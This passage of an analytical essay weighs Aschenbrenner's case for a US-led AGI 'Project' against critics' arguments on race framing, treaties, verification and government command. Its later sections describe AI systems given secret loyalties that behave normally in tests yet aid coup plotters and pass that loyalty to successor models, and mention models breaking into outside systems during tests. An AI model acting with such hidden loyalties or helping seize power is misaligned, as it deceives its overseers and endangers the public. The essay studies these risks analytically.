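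Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Leaders may neglect a common danger because they have learned to describe it in national terms, but they may also describe it that way because they already distrust each other and see an advantage to be gained. Sears accepted that both happen. He thought the outcome depended on how stable the balance of power was, how much influence the people making each case had at home, and what leaders believed about the threat. An essayist can affect the last two, but hardly the balance of power. The successes may also have been easier cases. Industry found substitutes for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and few generals saw much use for biological weapons. AI is more like atomic energy, because each side expects to gain a great deal from having it. That makes Sears's warning more relevant to AI, but it also supports Aschenbrenner's view that cooperation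 would be very hard.

### Thirty-one uses of "national security"

Futerman argued that Aschenbrenner had presented AGI as a national security issue and had made that view unusually persuasive. He counted 31 uses of "national security" in the series and only 6 of "humanity". Of the 7 uses of "existential", only one clearly referred to the danger that AGI poses to humanity, and 3 were about an "existential race" with China. He also pointed out that Aschenbrenner worried most about the theft of an automated AI researcher. Most people who warn about superintelligence fear the intelligence explosion itself.

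These counts show what Aschenbrenner emphasised, not what he believed or whether he was wrong. He was writing partly for officials in Washington, who use the phrase "national security" all the time. He also often discussed the end of the world without using the word "humanity". *The Free World Must Prevail* mentions "self-destruction" five times, and he devoted a whole chapter to alignment. Counting those words instead would give a different impression of the series.

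Futerman's case is stronger on Aschenbrenner's remedies. Aschenbrenner describes dangers to everyone, including new plagues, swarms of poisonous drones and AI systems that nobody can control, but his answer to each is that America and its allies must lead. He sums up his "AGI realism" by saying that superintelligence is a national security issue, that America must lead and that "we must not screw it up". Futerman notes that only the last of these is about a danger Americans and Chinese share. A reader could accept the call for American leadership and forget the warning, which is roughly how the cruder reading of the essay came about.

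Futerman thought this mattered because experts have influenced such contests before. Scientists helped persuade governments to act on the ozone layer and nuclear winter, although the atomic scientists failed to win international control of the bomb. Aschenbrenner had compared his circle to "Szilard and Oppenheimer and Teller". Futerman replied that Szilard and Oppenheimer came to regret much of what they had helped to start, and that Teller promoted false claims about Soviet capabilities during the 1980s debate over missile defence. He quoted an unnamed scholar who thought Aschenbrenner had faced a choice between "making a large impact and making a positive one".

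He also argued that securitisation would speed AGI up. If building AGI costs trillions of dollars, as Aschenbrenner thought, perhaps only a government that believed its survival was at stake would pay. Without such a belief, AGI would take longer and a pause would be easier to agree on. This part of the argument has held up poorly, because private investors paid for the build-out on about the schedule Aschenbrenner predicted, without any government first declaring an emergency.

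Futerman wanted experts to present AGI as a threat to all humanity instead. That is probably safer, but it also has dangers. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, a response to Sears's earlier work, warned that somebody has to decide what counts as humanity's interest, and that powerful states might pursue their own interests in its name. They also doubted that people can talk about security without dividing the world into "us" and "them". Emergency powers to protect the whole species could be harder to limit than those to protect one country. Some of Aschenbrenner's writing fits the warning about powerful states, because he says that American leadership would serve everyone.

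### Clare's reply

Stephen Clare's objection that Futerman had ignored incentives rests on a passage in the essay. Aschenbrenner argued that if both governments took AGI seriously enough to fear it, both would also realise that a few months could decide who dominates. Each would then be tempted to break any agreement, and would expect the other to be tempted too. A critic can't refute this claim about what governments would want by showing that Aschenbrenner chose the wrong words. Futerman admitted that he had missed the paragraph, but still thought it was too short to justify dismissing every treaty.

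Clare also thought Futerman had misread Aschenbrenner's patriotism. Futerman had written that Aschenbrenner believed American values must win the future. But Aschenbrenner says he supports freedom and democracy because "I don't know what the right values are", and wants a world in which people can keep trying different answers. On this reading, an American lead is a means of protecting everyone's future. Futerman replied that the motive made little difference, because starting an arms race for humanity's sake has the same effects as starting one for the nation's. He also doubted that the American national security establishment, which would run The Project, had a good record of protecting people's freedom to try different answers.

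Futerman replied that incentives depend on how states behave. Some theorists of international relations think that states mostly try to increase their power. Others, called defensive realists, think that states mostly want security and will settle for a stable balance if they can get one. Defensive states could have good reason to agree that nobody should build a technology that would make every nuclear deterrent useless. Futerman added that even if such an agreement would be unstable, an American race for superintelligence wouldn't necessarily be the safest alternative. Clare agreed that Aschenbrenner was far too dismissive of cooperation and that treating technology as a security contest often increases risk.

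The two positions are closer than they look, because an incentive affects an official only if the official believes in it. Policy changed when the White House changed hands in January 2025, even though the strategic value of AGI had not. Transformer reports that several Biden officials had thought AGI might be close and had tried to slow China down by restricting its access to chips. Several of Trump's advisers thought AGI was not close, and concluded that America would win by selling its technology as widely as possible. If officials with the same intelligence agencies can reach such different conclusions, persuasive writing could affect what they decide. But Clare is right that it is easier to persuade people of something true. If a lead of a few months would decide who dominates, officials would probably work that out eventually without an essay.

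### Treating the rival's choice as fixed

Mowshowitz traced the problem to the way Aschenbrenner reasoned about decisions. Someone who follows causal decision theory picks the action with the best consequences. In a race, such a person naturally takes the rival's behaviour as given and concludes that if China is going to race, America should too. Mowshowitz thought this reasoning makes a lot of possible cooperation look like inevitable conflict, and stops people from asking whether "your type of thinking was exactly what was causing the race".

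He prefers functional decision theory, in which a person chooses as if deciding for everyone who reasons in the same way. Suppose that officials in Washington and Beijing are equally well informed and think alike. If the Americans decide to race because they expect the Chinese to, the Chinese will decide to race for the same reason. If the Americans see that holding back is better for both, the Chinese may see it too. The idea is attractive, but it depends on the two governments reasoning very similarly, and neither would want to stake its survival on that.

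Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's simpler objection is that a country that starts racing makes its rival more likely to race. Causal decision theory can account for this effect if the person using it considers how the rival will react, so the objection doesn't need an unusual decision theory.

China's possible reaction to an American programme also makes a prediction of a race hard to test. Suppose there is a 30% chance that China will launch a crash programme if the United States doesn't, and a 90% chance if it does. Someone who predicts a Chinese programme and persuades Washington to start one then has a 90% chance of being right, but 60 of those 90 percentage points come from the American decision. A Chinese crash programme in 2028 would therefore not prove that Aschenbrenner had been right in 2024. To judge that, one would have to know what China would have done if the United States had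 not started first.

### Whether the essay alerted Beijing

Aschenbrenner wanted the American government to understand AGI before the Chinese government did, but he published his case openly online, in English. One commenter on *The Leopold Model Analysis and Reactions* thought this was very dangerous if Aschenbrenner was right. The commenter thought the essay was as likely to help China as the United States, and expected a Chinese government that took AI seriously to act faster and more competently. Harsimony thought any competent Chinese official would read the essay, given Aschenbrenner's standing in the field. Richard Hanania, a political writer who agreed that the labs could easily improve their security, raised the same worry in the title of his reply, *Will Leopold Awaken the Chinese Giant*.

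Aschenbrenner could answer that progress in AI would get Beijing's attention even without his essay. The American chip controls of October 2022 had already shown Chinese leaders, far more forcefully than any essay could, that Washington considered advanced AI a strategic technology. Another commenter suggested that war is less likely when both sides understand the strategic situation, because neither is then surprised by what the other does. This is a reasonable defence of writing about the danger in public, but a weaker one of telling Chinese readers that cooperation is "fanciful" and that America must win.

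There is little sign that the essay had the effect its critics feared. Nothing in the AI+ Initiative or the five-year plan suggests that Chinese planners adopted Aschenbrenner's view of superintelligence. If they read him, either they were apparently not convinced or they are concealing that they were. The danger was real when he published, and it is partly luck that it seems not to have happened so far. The lack of a visible Chinese response also counts slightly against Aschenbrenner's expectation that the facts would soon convince any government.

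### The race story in Washington

The claim that America is racing China to AI was popular in Washington long before the essay appeared in June 2024. Transformer traces it to 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030 and American defence companies took notice. That year, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was only a sales pitch.

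Companies then found the story useful. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt called for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chip-making equipment. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The Biden administration imposed its chip controls a month before ChatGPT's release and twenty months before Aschenbrenner's essay.

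The AGI part of the story is more recent. After ChatGPT appeared, some officials came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. Researchers worried about AI safety had been discussing these ideas for years, and some readers of the essay therefore blamed the safety community. They argued that if people spend a decade warning that an immensely powerful technology will arrive soon, somebody will decide to build it first. Transformer discloses that its main funder, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded two of the research organisations that influenced the Biden administration's thinking.

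In November 2024, five months after the essay, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The commission reports to Congress every year on the security implications of trade with China. Its recommendation is the clearest case of an official body asking for something like The Project, and people understandably suspected that Aschenbrenner was behind it.

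The timing and the shared comparison with the Manhattan Project are consistent with influence but don't prove it. Altman had made that comparison seven years earlier. One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, was an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company that had large Pentagon contracts and had been promoting the race with China for years. The recommendation also left out much of what was distinctive in the essay. It proposed long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, but not merging the labs or using a lead to slow down for safety. In online discussion of the recommendation, one reader thought the essay had probably been influential, while another pointed out that the background work was older. Both can be true, since an essay that officials were passing around could have made a familiar idea easier to propose.

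Congress has not created the programme. The Trump administration kept the language of a race but dropped most of the reasoning Aschenbrenner had attached to it. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". In its AI strategy of July 2025, the administration sought dominance by removing regulations, building data centres quickly and exporting American technology. Companies also cited the race to oppose safety laws. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a campaign site warning that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

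The essay is therefore hard to blame for starting a race, or for most of what Washington did in the name of one. Aschenbrenner's influence is easier to see among people who work on AI. One of Futerman's readers wrote that the essay had moved them strongly towards national security as the most promising path, and that Futerman's reply had left them chastened. Some people who work on AI advise governments, so the essay's influence could still grow if officials come to believe that AGI is near. Those officials would already have an argument for racing, although Aschenbrenner meant it to buy time for safety.

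Talk of a race has already done harm in China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI strategy, which opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant told the meeting this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. An American government that wanted an agreement with China would most need the support of those people.

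## Whether an international agreement was possible

Aschenbrenner wants an agreement with China, but only after the United States has clearly won the AGI race. Several critics want one before anyone wins. If an earlier agreement could hold, it would end the race, and The Project would lose much of its purpose.

### The breakout argument

Aschenbrenner's case against a treaty takes up one paragraph and one footnote of Situational Awareness. He calls the idea "fanciful" because the governments that would want a treaty are the ones most tempted to break it. A government has no reason to sign unless it takes superintelligence seriously, and one that takes it seriously enough to be afraid will also see that falling a few months behind could mean staying behind for good. Either side could leave the treaty, start an intelligence explosion and reach superintelligence first, and both would know this.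 Aschenbrenner calls this "breakout" and thinks it would be so easy that a treaty would not survive, at least if the race is close.

In a footnote, Aschenbrenner argues that nuclear arms control is not a reassuring precedent. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to deep cuts but kept thousands of warheads each. Neither side would have gained much by secretly building more, because the other could still have destroyed it. An agreement to have no nuclear weapons at all would be much less stable, since the first country to build a few could threaten everyone else. He thinks a ban on superintelligence would be unstable in the same way. He also cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a case where disarmament failed while technology was changing fast. But that treaty limited battleships for more than a decade before Japan withdrew, and a decade would be a very long time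 in AI.

Aschenbrenner cites climate treaties as a reason to doubt that countries could reach an agreement on AGI, and considers climate a far easier problem. It is easier in one way, because no country gains a decisive military advantage by burning more coal. But Futerman, posting as Deogin, points out that extraordinary measures against climate change would affect far more people than a halt to AGI would.

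Aschenbrenner argues that Chinese leaders would accept the later deal he favours because "their only option is to come to the table". His models for it in *IV. The Project* are the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the international agency that inspects nuclear sites, and Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s for sharing civilian nuclear technology. He describes American leadership, backed by military power, as the only approach that has ever worked.

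The United States and the Soviet Union largely wrote the Non-Proliferation Treaty together, and it mainly restrained countries that didn't yet have the bomb. The treaty is a good precedent for two leading powers keeping a weapon away from everyone else, but poor evidence that one of them could make the other give it up.

### What the argument leaves out

Some critics said that Aschenbrenner had ignored the option of an agreement altogether. Futerman wrote that Aschenbrenner seemed not even to consider pausing and had dismissed it as "clearly not the way", a phrase that *V. Parting Thoughts* in Situational Awareness applies to calls for an indefinite pause. That charge was too strong, and Futerman partly withdrew it on 30 July 2024, after Clare pointed him to the paragraph on treaties.

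Futerman had also accused Aschenbrenner of circular reasoning: America can't pause because it has to lead, and it has to lead because pausing won't work. The breakout argument avoids this by giving a reason to distrust treaties that doesn't assume America must win. But much of his case then rests on a single paragraph, which doesn't mention inspections.

The breakout argument also assumes that a country that breaks out gets something it can use. An online commenter suggested that a treaty would have very good prospects if both governments believed superintelligence was uncontrollable. Nobody would cheat to get a weapon likely to kill its owner. So the argument depends partly on optimism about alignment, though optimism in just one government would be enough to endanger the treaty.

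### A ban or a moratorium

Bensinger wanted the United States to lead an international alliance to prohibit smarter-than-human AI until the world is in a "radically different position". He thought governments should regard superintelligence as a doomsday device that would probably destroy everyone, including the country that built it. He argued that the Project would have to solve a series of unsolved scientific problems within a few years, whereas a ban would require governments to do something they do all the time. He thought a ban could still work even if governments overreacted or drew the line in the wrong place.

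His plan to confine frontier AI to a few monitored clusters was a fallback for governments that weren't yet convinced. It would treat every country that signed equally, and people could still rent time on the clusters and run existing models on their own machines. Monitoring would make a later shutdown possible, because governments have to locate clusters before they can switch them off.

An online critic of Bensinger's plan thought it wildly improbable that everyone who mattered would become frightened enough to act together, and joked that many terrible plans begin with "get everyone to agree with me." Futerman's case for a moratorium requires less agreement. He argued that states have an interest in preserving nuclear deterrence whether or not they fear losing control of AI. Neither the United States nor China had superintelligence, and neither could be sure of winning a race, so both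 might prefer that nobody build it. Each would watch the other for a secret project, and an implicit threat of force would back the agreement.

He also expected states to lose little from a moratorium, because they would only be giving up an enormous and dangerous expense they might never have wanted. This argument was more persuasive before private investors paid for the build-out, since a moratorium would now wipe out much of what those investors expect to earn.

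Supporters of a ban have since worked out more detail. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports building it. A month later Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at Bensinger's institute published a draft agreement that the United States and China would lead. It would limit the size of training runs and restrict research that could make superintelligence easier to build. Countries would have to declare and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Lifland and colleagues propose a more gradual approach, in which an industry-wide slowdown is followed by an international agreement.

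Few supporters expect a ban to last forever. Some hope to maintain one for about a decade and use the time to solve alignment, or to find a way to make people intelligent enough to solve it.

### What inspectors could see

Aschenbrenner's own forecast suggests that a country would struggle to break an agreement in secret. He expects the largest training cluster to need about 100 gigawatts of power, roughly a fifth of US electricity generation. A country could hardly hide the power stations, transmission lines and cooling equipment from satellites. It would also need millions of advanced chips, which only a few factories can make, so inspectors could count the chips as they left the factory and check where they went.

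Finding a cluster is easier than knowing what it is being used for. The same chips can train a forbidden model or run a permitted one for millions of customers, and neither country would want foreign inspectors reading its code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check. They include security features built into the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower protections. A government that cheated would have to get past several of these at once. But some of the equipment doesn't exist yet, and nobody has tested any of it against a government determined to defeat it.

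A country could still openly expel the inspectors, but inspections would limit what it gained by doing so. Suppose inspectors could report a forbidden training run within two weeks. If the other side had comparable clusters and restarted them at once, the cheater would be at most two weeks ahead. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could be decisive, so detecting the run within weeks would remove much of the temptation. Inspections would help less if the United States had much larger clusters than China. China would then have to worry that the United States could leave the agreement and win the race that followed, even if China noticed immediately.

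The bigger weakness is that training gets cheaper. If better algorithms go on saving half an order of magnitude of computing power a year, a training run that needs 100 gigawatts at first would need:

- 10 gigawatts after two years
- 1 gigawatt after four years
- 10 megawatts after eight years

An ordinary data centre can use 10 megawatts, so size and power use would by then do little to help inspectors identify training sites. A treaty could lower its limits each year, but inspectors would have to check more and more sites. This is why the draft from Bensinger's institute restricts research as well as training, although a few people working on algorithms are much harder to find than a power station. A limit on computing power would slow their work somewhat, since they need large experiments to test their ideas.

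The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem when they negotiated a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Instruments couldn't reliably tell a small underground test from an earthquake, so on-site inspections mattered. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the Americans asked for seven, though the two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording. That summer they agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance, and both continued testing underground.

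A treaty on AI could easily follow the same pattern. Governments would limit the giant training runs that satellites can see, and researchers would put more effort into methods that need less computing power. The treaty would still gain time, perhaps several years, but it would steadily weaken.

### The Baruch Plan

The most ambitious attempt to control a decisive weapon was the American plan that the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with uranium mining, and would inspect every country. No government could use a veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping its veto. The plan had effectively failed by the end of the year.

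This supports Aschenbrenner in one important respect. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and it continued throughout the negotiations. Both governments understood how dangerous the weapon was, but neither was willing to trust the other with it.

Futerman, by contrast, argues that one of the main reasons the Baruch Plan failed was that the United States already had the bomb and the Soviet Union didn't. Moscow wouldn't give up its own programme before Washington disarmed. Nobody has superintelligence, so neither side would have to disarm first. This difference is real, but it shrinks every month that AI speeds up research at American labs and not at Chinese ones. China would increasingly be in the Soviet Union's position in 1946, asked by its opponent to stop while it was still behind. The kind of agreement Futerman wanted would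 probably have been easier to reach in 2024.

Futerman also points out that drafting and negotiating the plan took only about a year, which suggests that diplomacy can move quickly, although the plan failed. He has some sympathy for the objection that Aschenbrenner's schedule doesn't leave enough time for an agreement, but answers that a temporary pause could create the time to negotiate something better.

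The Baruch Plan's failure also raises doubts about the offer Aschenbrenner wants to make to China. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with the bomb, offered to share the peaceful benefits of atomic energy with the Soviet Union if it accepted controls. Aschenbrenner recommends a similar deal, but Stalin rejected this one and built a bomb. Aschenbrenner could object that the American lead wasn't yet decisive, since the United States had only about nine bombs that year, and that superintelligence would leave China unable to refuse. That may be true, but a deal China couldn't refuse would be closer to a surrender, and its leaders would have strong reasons to stop the United States from gaining such a lead.

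### The odds of a deal

Mowshowitz gave a 60% chance that there was no good deal for the United States and China to make. He raised this to 80% after accounting for the need for both sides to agree and America's record of rejecting very good offers. Despite the risk of breakout, he thought there was at least a 50% chance that the two countries could in theory keep an agreement, partly because the clusters are so large and expensive, but he stressed that this didn't mean they would.

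Suppose, for illustration, that an attempt at a treaty has a 10% chance of success and that success removes the danger completely. Even on these fairly hopeful numbers, the attempt would probably fail, and the time lost would leave the world in more danger than if the United States had started The Project at once. The attempt could still be worth making if starting The Project at once were dangerous enough.

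Risk if the country tries = 0.9 × risk after a failed attempt

| Risk of catastrophe | Optimist about alignment | Pessimist about alignment |
|---|---|---|
| The Project, with no attempt at a treaty | 5% | 90% |
| After a failed attempt | 20% | 95% |
| Trying for a treaty | 18% | 85.5% |

Although both the optimist and the pessimist think a treaty has a 90% chance of failing, the pessimist should still try for one, while the optimist should go straight to The Project.

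In this example, a failed attempt at a treaty raises the optimist's risk by 15 percentage points and the pessimist's by only 5, but they would still disagree if it raised both by 5. With a 10% chance of success, trying would then give the optimist a 9% risk instead of 5%, and it would be better only for someone who puts the risk of The Project above 45%. To justify trying, the optimist would need at least a 50% chance of a treaty, and the pessimist would need only about 5%.

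This explains why arguments about diplomacy rarely persuade either side. A commenter who compared the two plans in much the same way attributed a risk estimate of 5% to Aschenbrenner and 90% to Bensinger's institute, and doubted that the gap would close soon. Evidence about alignment could close it more easily than evidence about China, but the alignment evidence so far doesn't clearly support either estimate.

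The table counts only catastrophe, but Aschenbrenner also fears a world that China dominates. Counting that too widens the disagreement. If China came to dominate whenever a treaty failed without a catastrophe, and this was just as bad as a catastrophe, the optimist's chance of a bad outcome from trying for a treaty would rise from 18% to 90%. The pessimist's would rise only from 85.5% to 90%, level with The Project, because the pessimist expects a failed treaty to end in catastrophe nearly every time. Most critics wouldn't count Chinese dominance as that bad. Mowshowitz gave about a 25% chance that a Chinese victory would lead to a dystopia where an American one wouldn't.

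The calculation also overstates the case for treaties, because it assumes that success removes all the danger, when an agreement could collapse ten years later. Clare warned that pursuing cooperation might bring its own dangers, including the spread of the technology and lasting authoritarian rule.

The argument also treats negotiation and The Project as alternatives, although a government could improve the labs' security and talk to Beijing at the same time. The damage from a failed attempt depends on what the country gives up while it negotiates. If the United States stopped its own labs for a year and China didn't, failure could be very damaging. Talks that leave the labs running would do almost no harm if they failed, but they don't reduce the danger until they produce an agreement.

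### The talks of 2026

The United States and China began limited talks on AI when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. They agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI. *Urgent* (2026), a notice from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, calls it a dialogue on artificial intelligence. The White House's name therefore doesn't show that the two countries agreed to the talks on superintelligence that Aschenbrenner's critics had asked for.

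The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the new working groups could keep problems from escalating. Neither government promised to limit the size of its training runs or to let the other inspect a data centre.

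The incident channel could still be useful. American models had broken into real outside systems during tests that summer. If a model did the same to a Chinese power company or military network, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and American officials would need a quick way to explain what had happened. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the partial test ban. Governments can use a hotline without trusting each other very much, which is probably why such agreements tend to come first.

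Trump appears less worried about AI than Xi. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) contrasts Trump's repeated dismissals of the idea that AI could threaten humanity with Xi's statement that the technology must develop under human control. Xi's statement didn't commit China to anything, but an American president who wanted limits could reasonably start from it. Bensinger's ban needs at least two governments that fear superintelligence, and in the autumn of 2026 Trump did not publicly share that fear.

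This shows that China was willing to discuss the dangers of AI before America had won, which Aschenbrenner gave his readers little reason to expect. It doesn't refute the breakout argument, because neither country has given up anything it might be tempted to take back. A small next step could be for each side to let the other count its largest clusters. Neither would have to slow down, and both would learn whether inspections work while a mistake would still do fairly little harm.

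## Whether a government should be in command

If no agreement stops the race, somebody will command the first superintelligence. Aschenbrenner thinks it has to be the US government. Some critics doubt that officials could manage such a project, and others are more afraid of what a government could do with a superintelligence if the project succeeded.

### The chain-of-command argument

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to be, at least at first, the most powerful weapon in the world. Democracies settled long ago that elected governments control the military, so he argues in *IV. The Project* that the radical proposal is to leave such a weapon with private companies. He asks readers to imagine Elon Musk with final command of the nuclear arsenal, or a nonprofit board that could decide to seize it. He also worries about ordinary lab employees, because nobody vets them and one could go rogue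 unnoticed.

Aschenbrenner calls this a Burkean argument, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century writer who trusted long-tested institutions more than newly designed ones. The US military could already kill almost every civilian in the country, or seize power. Nobody tries to restrain the government by giving companies their own nuclear arsenals. Aschenbrenner credits the courts, the Constitution and generals who refuse illegal orders with preventing such abuses for hundreds of years. By contrast, he writes that the labs' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested". He doesn't name the case, but he presumably means OpenAI, whose nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within days.

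One failure at one company is weak evidence about every way of governing a lab. But Aschenbrenner is right that no lab has institutions with a record comparable to that of the American constitution. A critic who rejects government command also has to say who should be in command instead.

He attaches large caveats. He wants the Senate to confirm the key officials, and he is "not confident that a government project would be competent" to handle an intelligence explosion. He thinks competence may be the most important open question about The Project, and complains that hardly anyone has worked on it. He also says the country will need the government "regardless of the Administration", so a supporter has to be willing to hand The Project to whichever president is in office, including one they consider dangerous.

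The argument appeals to people with very different politics. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, makes a left-wing case for public ownership on much the same ground, that oligarchs shouldn't control a weapon of mass destruction. Adam Thierer makes the free-market case against it in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He points out that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for central management or state ownership, in the name of safety, security or jobs. This pattern is a reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it doesn't settle whether AI is more like the internet or the atomic bomb.

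### The competence objection

Bensinger's thirty-digit combination lock is a comparison about government as much as about alignment. Suppose, for illustration, that The Project has to make thirty critical decisions and that one serious mistake ruins it. If its leaders get each decision right 95% of the time, they get all thirty right about 21% of the time:

0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21

Even if officials had a 99% chance of getting each decision right, they would fail overall about a quarter of the time. Many of these officials would not be leading experts, and some would hold mistaken beliefs about alignment. Bensinger adds that they could do everything Aschenbrenner asks and still fail for a reason outside their control. If superintelligence needed much less computing power than expected, the government couldn't keep a monopoly on it, and the lead would be too short.

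He also finds the plan psychologically odd, because it requires officials who understand the danger well enough to have any hope of aligning a superintelligence but choose to build one anyway. He thinks officials with that much foresight would choose a ban, which governments know how to impose and which leaves more room for mistakes.

The Manhattan Project is the obvious counterexample to the competence objection. After a bad start, the American government built an atomic bomb in less than four years, with the help of private contractors and some of the best physicists alive. But its scientists could test whether the bomb worked by setting one off in the desert, while the leaders of a government AGI project would have no comparable test for alignment.

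In 2024 Mowshowitz gave about a 70% chance that the government would take over the labs at least as far as Aschenbrenner predicted, if the rest of the forecast held. But he wasn't convinced that an arrangement like the Pentagon's with Boeing would let the government "truly call the shots". He thought Boeing had been hollowed out and had betrayed its mission in a way that a real arm of the government would never have been allowed to. He wondered who would feel in charge of The Project if its ties to the government were no closer than Boeing's.

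Aschenbrenner gives two assurances that are in tension. He tells people who distrust bureaucracy that The Project needn't look like nationalisation and can leave most of the work to the labs, and he tells people who distrust chief executives that it will put superintelligence under a proper chain of command. The more freedom the companies keep, the less control that chain of command gives the government. But if the government takes that freedom away, it will have to run the research itself.

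Aschenbrenner replies that private labs would face the same thirty decisions under commercial pressure, and he thinks relying on them is close to "praying for the best". Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse gives an example in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. The version of Anthropic's safety policy she examined let the company lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. A single project could set one threshold for pausing without worrying about American competitors.

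That is a good argument against leaving the labs to themselves, but a law that bound every lab would remove the same pressure, as it would with security. Regulators would need enough expertise to tell when a lab had crossed a threshold, but they wouldn't have to run the research. If Aschenbrenner is right that regulation would be too slow for an intelligence explosion, an official in charge of The Project would also have to decide too quickly, and with the same poor evidence.

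### How AI could make a coup easier

A competent project could be dangerous in another way, by making it easier for a president to break the law. Much of Aschenbrenner's case rests on the comparison with nuclear weapons, and Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that such analogies are misdirecting AI policy. An important difference is that nuclear weapons let a president destroy a country but not govern one. Governing takes soldiers, police officers, tax collectors and engineers. A president who wants to break the law needs many of them to go along with it, but superintelligence could do much of their work.

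Past coup plotters needed help too. Soldiers had to surround the parliament, and officials had to turn up for work the next morning. Any of them could refuse, stall or warn somebody. Suppose a plot depends on 20 people, each with an independent 90% chance of cooperating. All 20 will cooperate only about 12% of the time. If AI systems can replace all but three of them, the chance rises to 73%.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, explains how a leader could use AI to seize power. The simplest route is a workforce of AI systems that obeys one leader. A head of state could automate much of the army and the civil service with systems trained to follow their orders, and each replacement would remove a person who might have refused.

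Plotters could also give AI systems secret loyalties. Such a system would behave normally in tests and ordinary use but help the plotters when it got the chance. If a lab used it to build the next generation of systems, it could pass the loyalty on. Other institutions, including the armed forces, might then adopt the new systems without knowing about the loyalty. Davidson and colleagues also describe a small group that keeps the most capable systems for itself. The group could use them to plan strategy, break into computer networks and design new weapons, while its opponents had nothing comparable.

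Aschenbrenner noticed this danger in companies, where a chief executive plotting a coup would no longer need the staff, but he doesn't apply it to The Project. His defence of government command depends partly on generals refusing illegal orders, but AI that can replace a lab's engineers can presumably replace many of a general's soldiers too. The centuries of evidence he cites come from governments that needed people to carry out their orders.

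In the OpenAI affair, nearly all of the company's staff threatened to leave unless Altman returned, and the board gave way. Aschenbrenner treats this as a failure of governance, but it also shows that employees can stop the people formally in charge. A walkout would have been a much weaker threat to a lab that had automated most of its research.

Aschenbrenner could reply that developers should train the systems to obey the Constitution and refuse illegal orders, as a good general would. This would help, and might be more reliable than depending on people, who sometimes follow illegal orders. But the people who run The Project would control the training. Everyone else would need a way to check that the systems would put the law above those people's orders, and researchers can't yet reliably detect hidden goals in a model. Secrecy would also prevent most of the people qualified to do this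 checking from examining the systems.

### Rival labs as a check

Forethought's earlier paper on whether to merge the Western labs explains why a single project would make these risks worse. The project would have no American competitor with similar systems, so it would face no commercial pressure to sell its best models to the rest of the country. Competing labs would give more people access to advanced AI, because each has to keep selling better products to stay in business. Businesses, courts and members of Congress would then have some of the same capabilities as the government.

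A single project would also have closer ties to the White House. Forethought expects the government to work with AI labs however many there are, but the president's attention is limited, so if there were several labs, some would probably keep a degree of independence. A single lab and the government could come close to being one centre of power.

To reduce the danger, Forethought suggests that many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them, and that the law could forbid the project to lobby or to invest in the media. A proposal in the online discussion of the paper went further. One project would only train the basic models, and private companies would turn them into products. American labs would no longer race to train larger models, and the project couldn't profit from its monopoly. By the proposal's own account, nobody had yet shown how to enforce those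 limits.

The same problem applies to every rule of this kind, because a government can change its own rules, whereas a company facing competition can't simply opt out of it. Forethought asks what would stop a centralised project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power, and says it has seen no plan that seems nearly robust enough.

One reader objected that if AI systems are likely to take over, it hardly matters whether one person or several thought they were in command. Someone as pessimistic as Bensinger could fairly say this, but Aschenbrenner can't, because he hopes for a future in which alignment works. The danger of a coup is greatest in that future, since a person can use AI to seize power only if the AI reliably does what that person wants.

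But his own forecast raises a difficulty for Forethought. Rival labs can check each other only while their systems are roughly equal. If one company's AI speeds up its research and the others can't keep up, a single lab that no voter chose could become dominant. Separate labs also mean more chief executives who might be tempted to attempt a coup. A president who attempted one would start with far more power than any of them, including an army and the authority to keep secrets, but voters and Congress can at least remove a president while those institutions still work.

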